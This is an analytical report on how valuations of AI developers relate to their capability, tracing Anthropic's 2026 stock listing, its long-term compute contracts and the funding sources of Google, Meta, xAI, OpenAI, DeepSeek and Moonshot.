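Some highly valued laboratories have released no model, which is the clearest evidence that a high valuation does not imply a capable model. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, when it was less than a year old and had no product or revenue. Its valuation had quadrupled since January. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024, has a reported valuation of $32 billion but has not released a product or published any research.

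Rojas cites a count of 29 such research laboratories founded since June 2024, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent of the laboratories in that research were selling anything. Thinking Machines Lab has released a model, and its run rate passed $100 million in September 2026, but its $12 billion valuation dates from its first funding round, before it had launched a product.

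Investors can pay such prices without thinking the laboratory is likely to succeed. If Flapping Airplanes has a 1 percent chance of becoming worth $600 billion and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected value is $6 billion, before discounting for the wait. The valuation combines the chance of success with the size of the reward, so an outsider cannot work out either one from the valuation alone.

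The opposite mismatch occurs among developers of open-weight models. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the best of these models was only four or five months behind the frontier in May 2026, yet investors value the developers of the strongest ones at far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. One likely reason is that anyone with enough computers can run a downloadable model and sell access to it, so its developer collects only part of what customers pay. These developers also spend much less.

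Developers inside larger companies often have no separate valuation to compare. On December 3, Meta's market value was $1.63 trillion and Anthropic's was $1.58 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). But most of Meta's value comes from its advertising business. Similarly, Google's models are at the frontier, but its share price also reflects its search engine and other businesses.

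Valuation and capability diverged during 2026 even between OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that can be compared most fairly. One commentator, Mowshowitz, judged that Anthropic's models had struggled against those of OpenAI and others over the summer. Yet in August investors were discussing a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic, more than twice the valuation at which they had invested in May. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly throughout, which explains the investors' enthusiasm better than any ranking of the models does.

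Rankings also change too quickly for valuations to reflect them. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, about seven new frontier versions would have appeared between OpenAI's March round and Anthropic's listing in November, while OpenAI's valuation stayed at $852 billion.

### Anthropic's listing as a test

Anthropic's listing makes it possible to compare a series of prices with what investors knew about the company at each point. The comparison needs a consistent share count. Parekh explains that headlines valuing the company at $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion described the same offer. The lower figure counted only existing shares, while the higher, "fully diluted" figure also counted employees' options and shares they had yet to receive. The table uses the fully diluted count throughout, about 18 billion shares. From November 10 on, it divides each valuation by the end-of-October run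 rate of $81 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Fully diluted valuation | Multiple of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28, private round | – | $965 billion | 20 |
| August, investors' expectations | – | $2 trillion | 31 |
| November 10, filed range | $70–78 | $1.26–1.4 trillion | 16–17 |
| November 18, offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion | 18 |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | 25 |
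| November 19, close | $97.17 | $1.7 trillion | 22 |
| November 24, lowest close | about $81 | $1.5 trillion | 18 |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion | 24 |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion | 27 |

News about the company easily explains the rise in Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Over those months its revenue run rate more than tripled from $14 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, up from $4.8 billion in the first quarter, and its first quarterly operating profit. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) noted that the May round put Anthropic's valuation above OpenAI's for the first time.

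The talk of a $2 trillion valuation in August is harder to explain, because the expected valuation had doubled since May while the run rate had grown by about 40 percent, to $65 billion. Nobody had bought shares at a $2 trillion valuation. In Peterson's model, that valuation raises the revenue Anthropic needs in year ten to $3.12 trillion in the reference case, or $820 billion in the favourable one.

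By early November investors were asking for a much lower price. Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026) relays reports that potential investors were discussing $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, and that some thought $1.5 trillion too high. Anthropic's quarterly growth had slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, which supported a lower valuation, but its run rate was still rising and shares across the AI industry were falling. A chart published with *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) shows the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, down 17.9 percent between October 6 and November 20. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 47.5 percent. Much of the fall in Anthropic's expected valuation probably came from this wider market decline.

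Anthropic set its offer price at $83 eight days after filing a range of $70 to $78, and it sold about 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. Its published accounts had not changed in those eight days, but the bankers had learned how many shares investors wanted and at what price.

Anthropic's first day of trading is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the share price measures the company. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above what IPO investors had paid the evening before, and briefly reached $114.99. Within about half an hour they had dropped to nearly $97, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). On a fully diluted basis, the company's market value fell by about $260 billion in that half hour, more than investors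 had valued the whole company at in September 2025.

Very small changes in opinion can produce moves of this size. If Peterson's discount rate for Anthropic rises from 15 to 16 percent and every revenue figure stays the same, the company's value drops by 13 percent, almost exactly the fall from the opening price to the close. Investors could have caused that fall by becoming slightly more nervous, even if they learned nothing about Claude or its customers that morning. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3 percent the same day.

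The offering of 980 million shares was also only about 7 or 8 percent of the company's total, so a limited number of eager buyers could move the price a long way. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

The price kept swinging after the first day. Anthropic's shares fell by more than 11 percent on November 20, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026), while Nvidia's fell by 14 percent. Both ended sharply lower again on November 24, as CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) reported. That drop took Anthropic's shares below their offer price. They began to recover the next day, while AI infrastructure stocks kept falling, according to Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*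 (2026).

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on November 30 after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. If the share price mainly reflected how soon Anthropic would have a better model, the delay should have lowered it. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) suggests that the market welcomed the company's caution and that bargain hunters bought shares after the previous week's low. The wider market's rise that day may also have contributed, as may a Reuters report that Anthropic had discovered weaknesses in some encryption, which is evidence of capability. One day of trading is not enough to separate these explanations.

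By December 3 the shares had risen for six straight sessions and stood nearly 50 percent above their lowest close. MarketWatch reported that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 later in the month, which requires funds that track the index to buy its shares. But Nasdaq announced this only late that day, so it can't explain the earlier gains unless investors expected it. The six-day recovery added roughly $700 billion to the fully diluted valuation, almost as much as OpenAI's pre-money valuation in March.

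The rise to $965 billion followed Anthropic's revenue, and slower growth may explain part of the autumn decline. The moves after November 10 were just as large, but there were no new accounts to explain them. They mostly reflect changes in how much investors would pay for the same prospects.

### What investors know and what their money buys

Investors have an advantage over the public because they see figures the company has not published. In May, Anthropic's backers could consider its expected second-quarter revenue and profit, months before the company released quarterly accounts. The forecast was slightly low. An outsider who took the rise in Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion as a sign that business was going unusually well would have been right. Professional investors in a private round have usually studied the accounts and have their own money at stake, so their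 price deserves more weight than a stranger's opinion.

That argument is strongest for revenue, which accounts can document. It is weaker for capability, because everyone can see scores on public tests but not investors' private impressions of unreleased models. Peterson also points out that public documents cannot show what investors in these rounds expected. A high price might reflect confidence in the next model, in selling more of the current one, or in reselling the shares at a higher price.

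A better reason to take valuations seriously is that they help determine who can afford the next model. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share by selling about 5 percent of the company, fully diluted. At the May valuation, it would have had to sell more than 8 percent to raise the same amount. Almost all of the money went to Anthropic itself, and it would cover about two years of compute at the company's third-quarter rate of spending. Investors' expectation that a developer will succeed can therefore help it succeed, because a higher valuation makes it easier to raise money for compute.

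Money does not guarantee the most capable models. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and Meta has one of the largest advertising businesses in the world, yet both still trail the leaders. A company valued in the billions cannot always afford even an ordinary attempt at the frontier. Flapping Airplanes' $1 billion would have paid for about three months of Anthropic's research compute in 2025, which is one reason Flapping Airplanes is betting on methods that need less data.

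A high valuation also helps only if it lasts until the company next needs to sell shares. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell about 617 million new shares at its November 24 closing price, but only 413 million at its December 3 closing price.

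## Long-term compute contracts: security and risk

Developers get most large blocks of compute through contracts they sign years in advance, and many of those contracts require payment even if the developer's business shrinks. Raising money does not immediately give a developer more compute, because a company that wants thousands of extra chips next month can rent only what others have spare, usually at a high price.

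### Why developers sign so early

A data centre needs chips, a building and a power supply, all of which take a long time to arrange. Memory chips were especially scarce in 2026. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, reports that contract prices for ordinary memory rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter. New factories will not add much supply until 2027 or 2028, and the leadership of SK hynix, one of the three main producers, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. Buildings and power are also slow to arrange. Cape Fear Advisors cites a twenty-year lease in Kentucky that the data centre company TeraWulf disclosed in July 2026, under which about 401 megawatts will arrive in stages across 2027 and 2028.

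Developers have to order compute before they know how much they will need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Dario Amodei said Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little compute and might not earn enough to pay for it if it ordered too much. Amodei said the company plans around a forecast near the 10th percentile, meaning a level of growth it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

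Even so, Anthropic ordered too little compute for 2026. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, which made up about half of its compute bill. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company blamed its $567 million operating loss for the quarter mainly on this compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

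Signing early also carries a price risk, because a contract can lock in shortage prices after the shortage ends. Matsuoka estimates that the full cost of using chips bought in 2026 is 3.2 times the running cost of older chips that are already paid for. For chips bought in 2027, the ratio drops to about 1.9. These figures come from a model with many assumed inputs, but they suggest that 2026 was an expensive year to buy.

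### What different contracts require

Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer pays for an agreed amount of compute even if it uses less. If it commits to $10 billion a year and uses $7 billion, it still owes $10 billion. A lease has a similar effect because the developer owes rent on particular chips or buildings for a fixed term, even if they stand idle.

A developer can leave a cancellable contract after giving notice, and it owes only the payments due up to the date it leaves. A conditional contract takes effect only once a condition is met, such as the supplier finding a site or a loan. Until then, the developer owes nothing for the capacity but can't rely on receiving it.

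Announced plans are not legally binding. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report, mentions the best-known one, Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. A supplier can enforce only the contracts OpenAI has signed with it, not the $500 billion announcement.

Developers can combine these forms to delay the riskiest decisions. Anthropic has begun leasing chips in dedicated data centres, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. It secures the buildings and power early, then orders chips once it knows more about its needs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. But delaying chip orders does not remove the risk in the power contracts, some of which run for 20 years,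 four times as long as the chip leases, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it prepared to go public. In late September 2026, Reuters obtained a confidential draft of its prospectus, which listed at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners over about a decade. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) gives the dates and exit terms.

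| Partner | Amount in the September draft | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall in spending |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | Similar terms to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 – May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
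| Broadcom-related leases | $161.2 billion | – | Only after a default |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Mostly on 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | – | – |

Anthropic disclosed that about 80 percent of the $518 billion was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The first four rows add up to $413.7 billion, almost exactly that share. The xAI and AMD agreements make up the rest of the total.

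The agreements with xAI, which SpaceX owns, are much easier to leave. Anthropic first leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips, for about $1.25 billion a month. In May, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on both sides, and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The companies later expanded the arrangement, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found that by October it consisted of two agreements costing about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side could give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March, so Anthropic could leave both by the end of May.

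In its public filing in October, Anthropic raised the maximum value of the SpaceX deals to $120.5 billion, roughly equal to paying $3.1 billion a month from October 2026 to the end of 2029. If Anthropic gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, it would owe no more than about $25 billion from October onwards. But SpaceX can also end the agreements, so they protect Anthropic if its revenue falls but give it little protection if SpaceX wants the chips back or finds a customer willing to pay more.

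### Why the reported totals differ

Between September and November, the press reported totals for Anthropic's commitments ranging from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes.

| Total | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft prospectus, reported September 29 | The six partners above, with xAI at its maximum |
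| Up to $750 billion | Draft prospectus, reported October 20 | Also counts other cloud companies and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| $417 billion | Public filing, October 26 | Leases for compute and infrastructure |
| At least $475 billion | Public filing, October 26 | Purchases of cloud compute |
| $542–567 billion | Public filing, October 26 | The $417 billion plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
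| $895.4 billion | Amended filing, November 2 | All purchase and lease commitments |
| $900.9 billion | Amended filing, November 10 | The same, updated |

The $750 billion figure comes from Parekh, whose breakdown shows that it included both signed contracts and ones Anthropic had not yet agreed to. Forlini describes the $417 billion as deals signed on December 31, 2025, with terms of one to 20 years. That date is doubtful, because Global Data Center Hub reports only $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started by June 30, 2026. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes the $417 billion only as future leases.

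*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion in cloud compute purchases, including deals with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Together with the leases, these purchases come to about $892 billion, close to the $895.4 billion that Anthropic disclosed a week later. Earlier headlines had reported only the leases, so Anthropic's obligations probably did not double in that week. Neither total includes contracts without fixed dollar amounts, which Anthropic estimates could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

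EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in contracts that are conditional or carry termination rights. The other $681.6 billion, or 76 percent, is firm. That is close to the original 80 percent, although the two figures use slightly different criteria.

Payments due soon are firmer still. Of the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027, only $4.3 billion is conditional or terminable by this measure. That is less than two months of payments to SpaceX at the full rate, so the category seems to leave out most of what Anthropic could save by ending its SpaceX agreements. If the $69.8 billion includes a full year of payments to SpaceX, ending the agreements as early as possible would save another $12 billion to $19 billion, and between two thirds and three quarters of the year's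 payments would be unavoidable.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitments. About four fifths of its revenue comes from usage-based charges, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has started offering lower prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would shift some of the risk to them.

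### OpenAI's contract with Oracle

OpenAI's largest known contract is with Oracle, a software company that has become a major builder of AI data centres. *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) puts its value at $300 billion over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. That average exceeds OpenAI's total revenue, which was running at nearly $50 billion a year at the end of September.

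Oracle must build the data centres before OpenAI pays to use them. Stan (2026), in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*, reports that Oracle spent $5.7 billion more than it had forecast in the fiscal year to May 2026. In November, Oracle sold shares for about $9.9 billion after costs and bonds for about $10.0 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The bonds pay 7 to 8.65 percent interest, or $700 million to $865 million a year in total.

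On November 20, Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfil its contract with OpenAI. Dina (2026) notes in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that the company also dismissed in advance any press reports to the contrary. Oracle did sell the shares and bonds, but $20 billion is little more than a third of what it spent on data centres in the previous year, and it intends the money to last through fiscal 2030.

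The rest of the plan depends on suppliers, who will let Oracle pay later, and on customers, some of whom will pay in advance or provide their own hardware. Oracle doesn't expect its operations to bring in more cash than it invests until the second half of fiscal 2028. Until then, it is exposed to any customer that delays a payment. Still, Oracle has nearly finished its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its Astra model, and it has its permits for a second large site in Shackelford County.

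OpenAI's overall plans have been less stable than this contract. In November 2025, Sam Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods. If the $1.4 trillion were spread evenly over the eight years, about $875 billion would be spent by the end of 2030, so the newer figure is about 30 percent lower. The reduction would be smaller if OpenAI had planned to do most of the spending after 2030.

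The Oracle contract could account for up to half of the $600 billion, and OpenAI's expanded Amazon contract accounts for another large part. These are signed contracts, which OpenAI can revise much less freely than its plans. Because OpenAI is still private, it has not had to publish exit terms in as much detail as Anthropic did.

### How a promise becomes a supplier's collateral

Suppliers borrow against these contracts. A developer promises to pay for capacity for several years, and lenders treat the future payments as security for a loan to the supplier. The supplier buys chips with the loan and repays it from the developer's payments. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 because other companies were financing the buildings and chips against its promise to rent them.

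Lenders sometimes want more than the developer's promise to pay. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it and might have to repay that part if Anthropic stopped paying. Dina reports that Broadcom has also sought $60 billion of debt to fund its chips for Anthropic.

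Doubts about a developer can quickly affect its suppliers. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces what happened on October 8, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's yearly revenue rate was approaching $50 billion. Investors had been working with a figure of about $70 billion. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8 percent that day, Oracle's fell 6 percent and Broadcom's fell 5 percent. According to the report, the two revenue figures differed because investors had adjusted OpenAI's upwards to include sales through cloud companies, as Anthropic's does. The timing alone does not prove that the report caused the falls, but if it did, suppliers lost market value although OpenAI had not lost any customers.

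Developers can also suffer if lenders do not fund their suppliers. Some suppliers are tiny compared with the contracts they hold. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that an AI developer's commitment to Nscale equals 3,133 times Nscale's yearly revenue, so Nscale must borrow to deliver. Anthropic warns that capacity it has ordered may arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all if its suppliers cannot borrow. Nscale has promised only to make its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract ends if Lambda fails to secure its building.

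Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. SpaceX competes with those companies to rent out compute, so he has an interest in the matter. But if he is even partly right, a long-term contract with a small supplier guarantees much less than its size suggests.

### What fixed costs do when revenue falls

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $80 billion a year, spends $50 billion on compute and $20 billion on everything else, and has $10 billion left. Its revenue then falls by 25 percent, to $60 billion.

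If the developer can cut all of its compute in proportion, compute costs $37.5 billion and it still has $2.5 billion left. If 80 percent of its compute is fixed, it must still pay $40 billion for that share and can cut only the remaining $10 billion, to $7.5 billion. Compute then costs $47.5 billion and the developer loses $7.5 billion.

In general, the result after revenue falls by a fraction d is

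result = R × (1 − d) − C × [f + (1 − f) × (1 − d)] − O

where R is revenue, C is compute, O is other costs and f is the fixed share of compute. Setting the result to zero gives the largest fall the developer can absorb without a loss:

d = (R − C − O) / [R − (1 − f) × C]

| Fixed share of compute | Result after a 25% fall in revenue | Largest fall without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.5 billion | 33% |
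| 50% | −$3.75 billion | 18% |
| 80% | −$7.5 billion | 14% |
| 100% | −$10 billion | 12.5% |

Cancellable capacity is worth more than its share of the total suggests. If the developer with 80 percent fixed compute cancelled all of its flexible capacity instead of a quarter of it, it would break even. It would have a fifth less compute, but also fewer customers to serve.

Growing commitments can cause a loss even if revenue doesn't fall. If the same developer's contracts raised its compute bill from $50 billion to $65 billion the next year and its revenue stayed the same, it would lose $5 billion. Anthropic's real position is closer to this. Its latest filing shows $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, compared with about $39 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of compute spending. About $381 billion more falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average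 of about $117 billion a year. If its other costs stay near $18.5 billion a year, their recent level without non-cash charges, Anthropic will need average revenue of about $136 billion a year to cover both, compared with a revenue run rate of $81 billion at the end of October.

However, a company can stay solvent through losses if it has enough cash to cover them. Anthropic had $131.7 billion at the end of June. It then raised $81.3 billion in its listing and $26.0 billion from seven of its suppliers, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If its revenue dropped to 75 percent of the October run rate and stayed there, and it paid every commitment on schedule, its cash would last until about mid-2030. This rough estimate ignores equipment purchases and any savings from contracts it could leave, but it suggests that Anthropic would have years to respond.

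OpenAI has less financial slack. It expects to burn $278 billion by 2030 even if its plans succeed, so it depends on raising more money in the meantime.

### Why old obligations can deter new investors

A developer in financial difficulty may be unable to fund even good projects. The economist Stewart Myers explained why in 1977, in an argument now known as debt overhang. When a company owes more than it can pay, part of the gain from any new investment goes to its existing creditors, so investors who would pay for the whole project receive only what is left.

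Suppose a developer owes suppliers $40 billion for capacity it can neither use nor resell, and its business is worth $30 billion. A new model would cost $10 billion and earn $15 billion, creating $5 billion of value. But the company would then be worth $45 billion, and suppliers would take the full $40 billion they are owed. New investors would put in $10 billion and get back at most $5 billion, so they would refuse.

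The condition for new money is

V ≥ I + S

where V is what the project earns, I is what it costs and S is the shortfall on existing debts. With a shortfall of $10 billion, a $10 billion project has to earn at least $20 billion before anyone will finance it.

Under a long-term compute contract, a developer still receives computing capacity in return for its payments, whereas a borrower repaying ordinary debt has usually spent the money already. The contract therefore creates an overhang only to the extent that the payments exceed what the capacity is worth. In late 2026 Anthropic was paying much more for short-term compute than for comparable compute under its long-term contracts, so those contracts were probably an asset that new investors would value.

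This could change quickly in a funding drought. If many developers cut their spending at once, much more spare capacity would become available and its price would fall. Contracts that looked cheap would become expensive just as developers needed new investors. Matsuoka estimates that under announced plans total capacity will grow about 2.6-fold by 2029. Demand, measured in tokens, would have to roughly double every year for four years to keep new data centres solvent. If efficiency improved more slowly, growth of about 60 percent a year would be enough.

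### Would suppliers enforce the contracts?

In the overhang example, suppliers would collect more if they reduced their claim from $40 billion to $34 billion. New investors would then receive $11 billion for their $10 billion, so they would fund the model. Suppliers would collect the $34 billion, compared with $30 billion if they insisted on the full amount. A US bankruptcy court could also let the developer abandon its contracts, leaving suppliers to claim damages alongside its other creditors.

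Renegotiation is harder when there are many suppliers, because each one gains if the others make the concessions. It is also harder when a supplier has borrowed against the contract. Oracle owes its bondholders interest whatever OpenAI pays. A company that exists only to lease chips to Anthropic may need its lenders' agreement to lower the rent. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have more freedom to make concessions, since they have other income and could use spare chips for their own AI products. They also own shares in Anthropic that would lose value if the company failed.

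How a supplier treats a struggling developer depends as much on the compute market as on the supplier's own position. When compute is scarce, the supplier can release the developer and rent the chips to someone else. The developer avoids the debt but may lose its place at the frontier. In a glut, the supplier has no replacement customer, so it has a strong reason to keep the developer by deferring or reducing its payments. Enforcement is most dangerous when there is a glut and suppliers cannot afford to wait for payment.

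Long-term compute contracts are most useful when investors pull back but customers keep buying. A developer whose revenue holds up can keep receiving compute at agreed prices for years, while rivals without contracts have to raise money and find capacity at the same time. If customers leave too, the contracts drain the developer's cash, and how long it survives depends on how much it raised beforehand and how much of its contracted compute it can cancel. Anthropic's reserves and its exit from the SpaceX agreements make sudden insolvency unlikely. OpenAI is more exposed, because its Oracle contract alone costs more per year than OpenAI was earning, and it still needs new funding.

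A long contract also secures compute only if the supplier continues to provide it. SpaceX could give notice from January 2027 and withdraw the first of its capacity by early April. Cape Fear Advisors points out that nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable contracts falls due after September 2027. If SpaceX withdrew early and smaller suppliers could not borrow, Anthropic could run short of compute despite having hundreds of billions of dollars of it under contract.

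## Which developers depend on outside investors

A developer needs continued funding to honour its compute contracts. Google and Meta can use their advertising profits. xAI belongs to SpaceX, a listed company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Anthropic and OpenAI have only their customers and investors to fund them. Among the leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, while Moonshot raises money much as American start-ups do.

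### Who pays for each developer

| Developer | Main source of money | Cash and spending | Recent fundraising | What would cut the money off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Profits of its parent, Alphabet | $127 billion in cash at the end of 2025; $91 billion of capital spending that year | Plans to raise $80 billion, known by June 2026 | A long advertising slump, or a decision by Alphabet's founders, who hold most of the votes |
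| Meta | Advertising profits | $82 billion in cash at the end of 2025; $72 billion of capital spending that year | $30 billion of bonds, October 2025 | A long advertising slump, or a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes |
| xAI | SpaceX's other businesses and shareholders | Up to $3.1 billion a month coming in from Anthropic for compute | $85.7 billion from SpaceX's listing, June 2026 | Anthropic ending its leases, or SpaceX putting other projects first |
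| Anthropic | Customers and shareholders | $131.7 billion in cash at the end of June 2026; $9.9 billion of compute in the third quarter | $81.3 billion from its listing and $26 billion from a private placement, November 2026 | Customers leaving while Amazon or Google pulls back |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | Expected cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 | $11 billion, November 2026 | A failed funding round before its planned 2027 listing |
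| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer | No published accounts | No outside investment through 2025 | Losses at the fund, or a change of mind by the founder |
| Moonshot | Chinese technology companies and venture capital | More than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash at the end of 2025 | $500 million, December 2025 | Investors refusing the next round |

The Google and Meta figures come from their 2025 accounts and cover the whole company, including data centres unrelated to frontier models. Alphabet's operations brought in about $165 billion that year and Meta's about $116 billion, so both could pay for all their capital spending without outside investors. Google has since decided to raise money anyway, but a company with that much income can postpone a sale of shares or bonds if the terms are poor.

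SpaceX relies on both outside investors and its own income. Its June listing raised $85.7 billion, including the extra shares its bankers had an option to sell, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). xAI must share that money with SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. Some of SpaceX's income comes from Anthropic, a rival that rents its data centres.

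Anthropic no longer needs investors to cover its running costs, but it still relies heavily on two of them, Amazon and Google. Its filing projected that Amazon would hold 14.7 percent of the company after the listing and Google 13.7 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces. The filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." If Amazon stopped promoting Claude, Anthropic could lose sales, a source of capital and the goodwill of a major supplier at once.

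OpenAI depends on investors the most. In the third quarter, it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion*, 2026). *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports a loss of $13.5 billion, using a different measure.

Investors sent OpenAI $11 billion on November 6, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). At that rate, $11 billion would last about three months and the full $20 billion about five. The $122 billion from its March round would last 32 months, so OpenAI is probably not close to running out, but it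 can't carry out its spending plans without raising much more.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose profits paid for DeepSeek's early models. DeepSeek therefore didn't need outside investors, but it depended on one man's wealth. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has had to raise money from investors repeatedly. Its cash at the end of 2025 would have paid for less than two weeks of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. Alibaba, one of its largest backers, bought about 36 percent of Moonshot for roughly $800 million in the year to March 2024. Alibaba also sells cloud computing and makes its own models, so Moonshot, like Anthropic, has an investor that is also a supplier and competitor.

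### How a supplier's investment comes back as sales

When a cloud company or chip maker buys shares in a developer, the developer often spends the money on that investor's products, as Anthropic did after Amazon invested in it.

Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' review of Amazon's filings. It invested another $5 billion in April 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more if the companies met certain milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon's total could reach $33 billion.

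Anthropic in turn promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year. The $25 billion Amazon offered in April would cover a little over two years of those payments. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the supplier delivers capacity.

Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, after a funding round raised the value of its holding. At Anthropic's market value on December 3, a 14.7 percent stake was worth about $230 billion, seven times the maximum Amazon had agreed to invest.

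Google and Microsoft have similar arrangements with Anthropic. The table compares what each has offered to invest with the minimum Anthropic must spend on its services. The figure for Google's investment comes from Parameter, a financial news site.

| Supplier | Investment offered | Anthropic's minimum spending | Spending per dollar offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $33 billion | $110.0 billion | $3.33 |
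| Google | Up to $40 billion | $121.3 billion | $3.03 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | $44.9 billion | $8.98 |

Even if all three investors paid in full, their money would cover only 28 percent of what Anthropic has promised them. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

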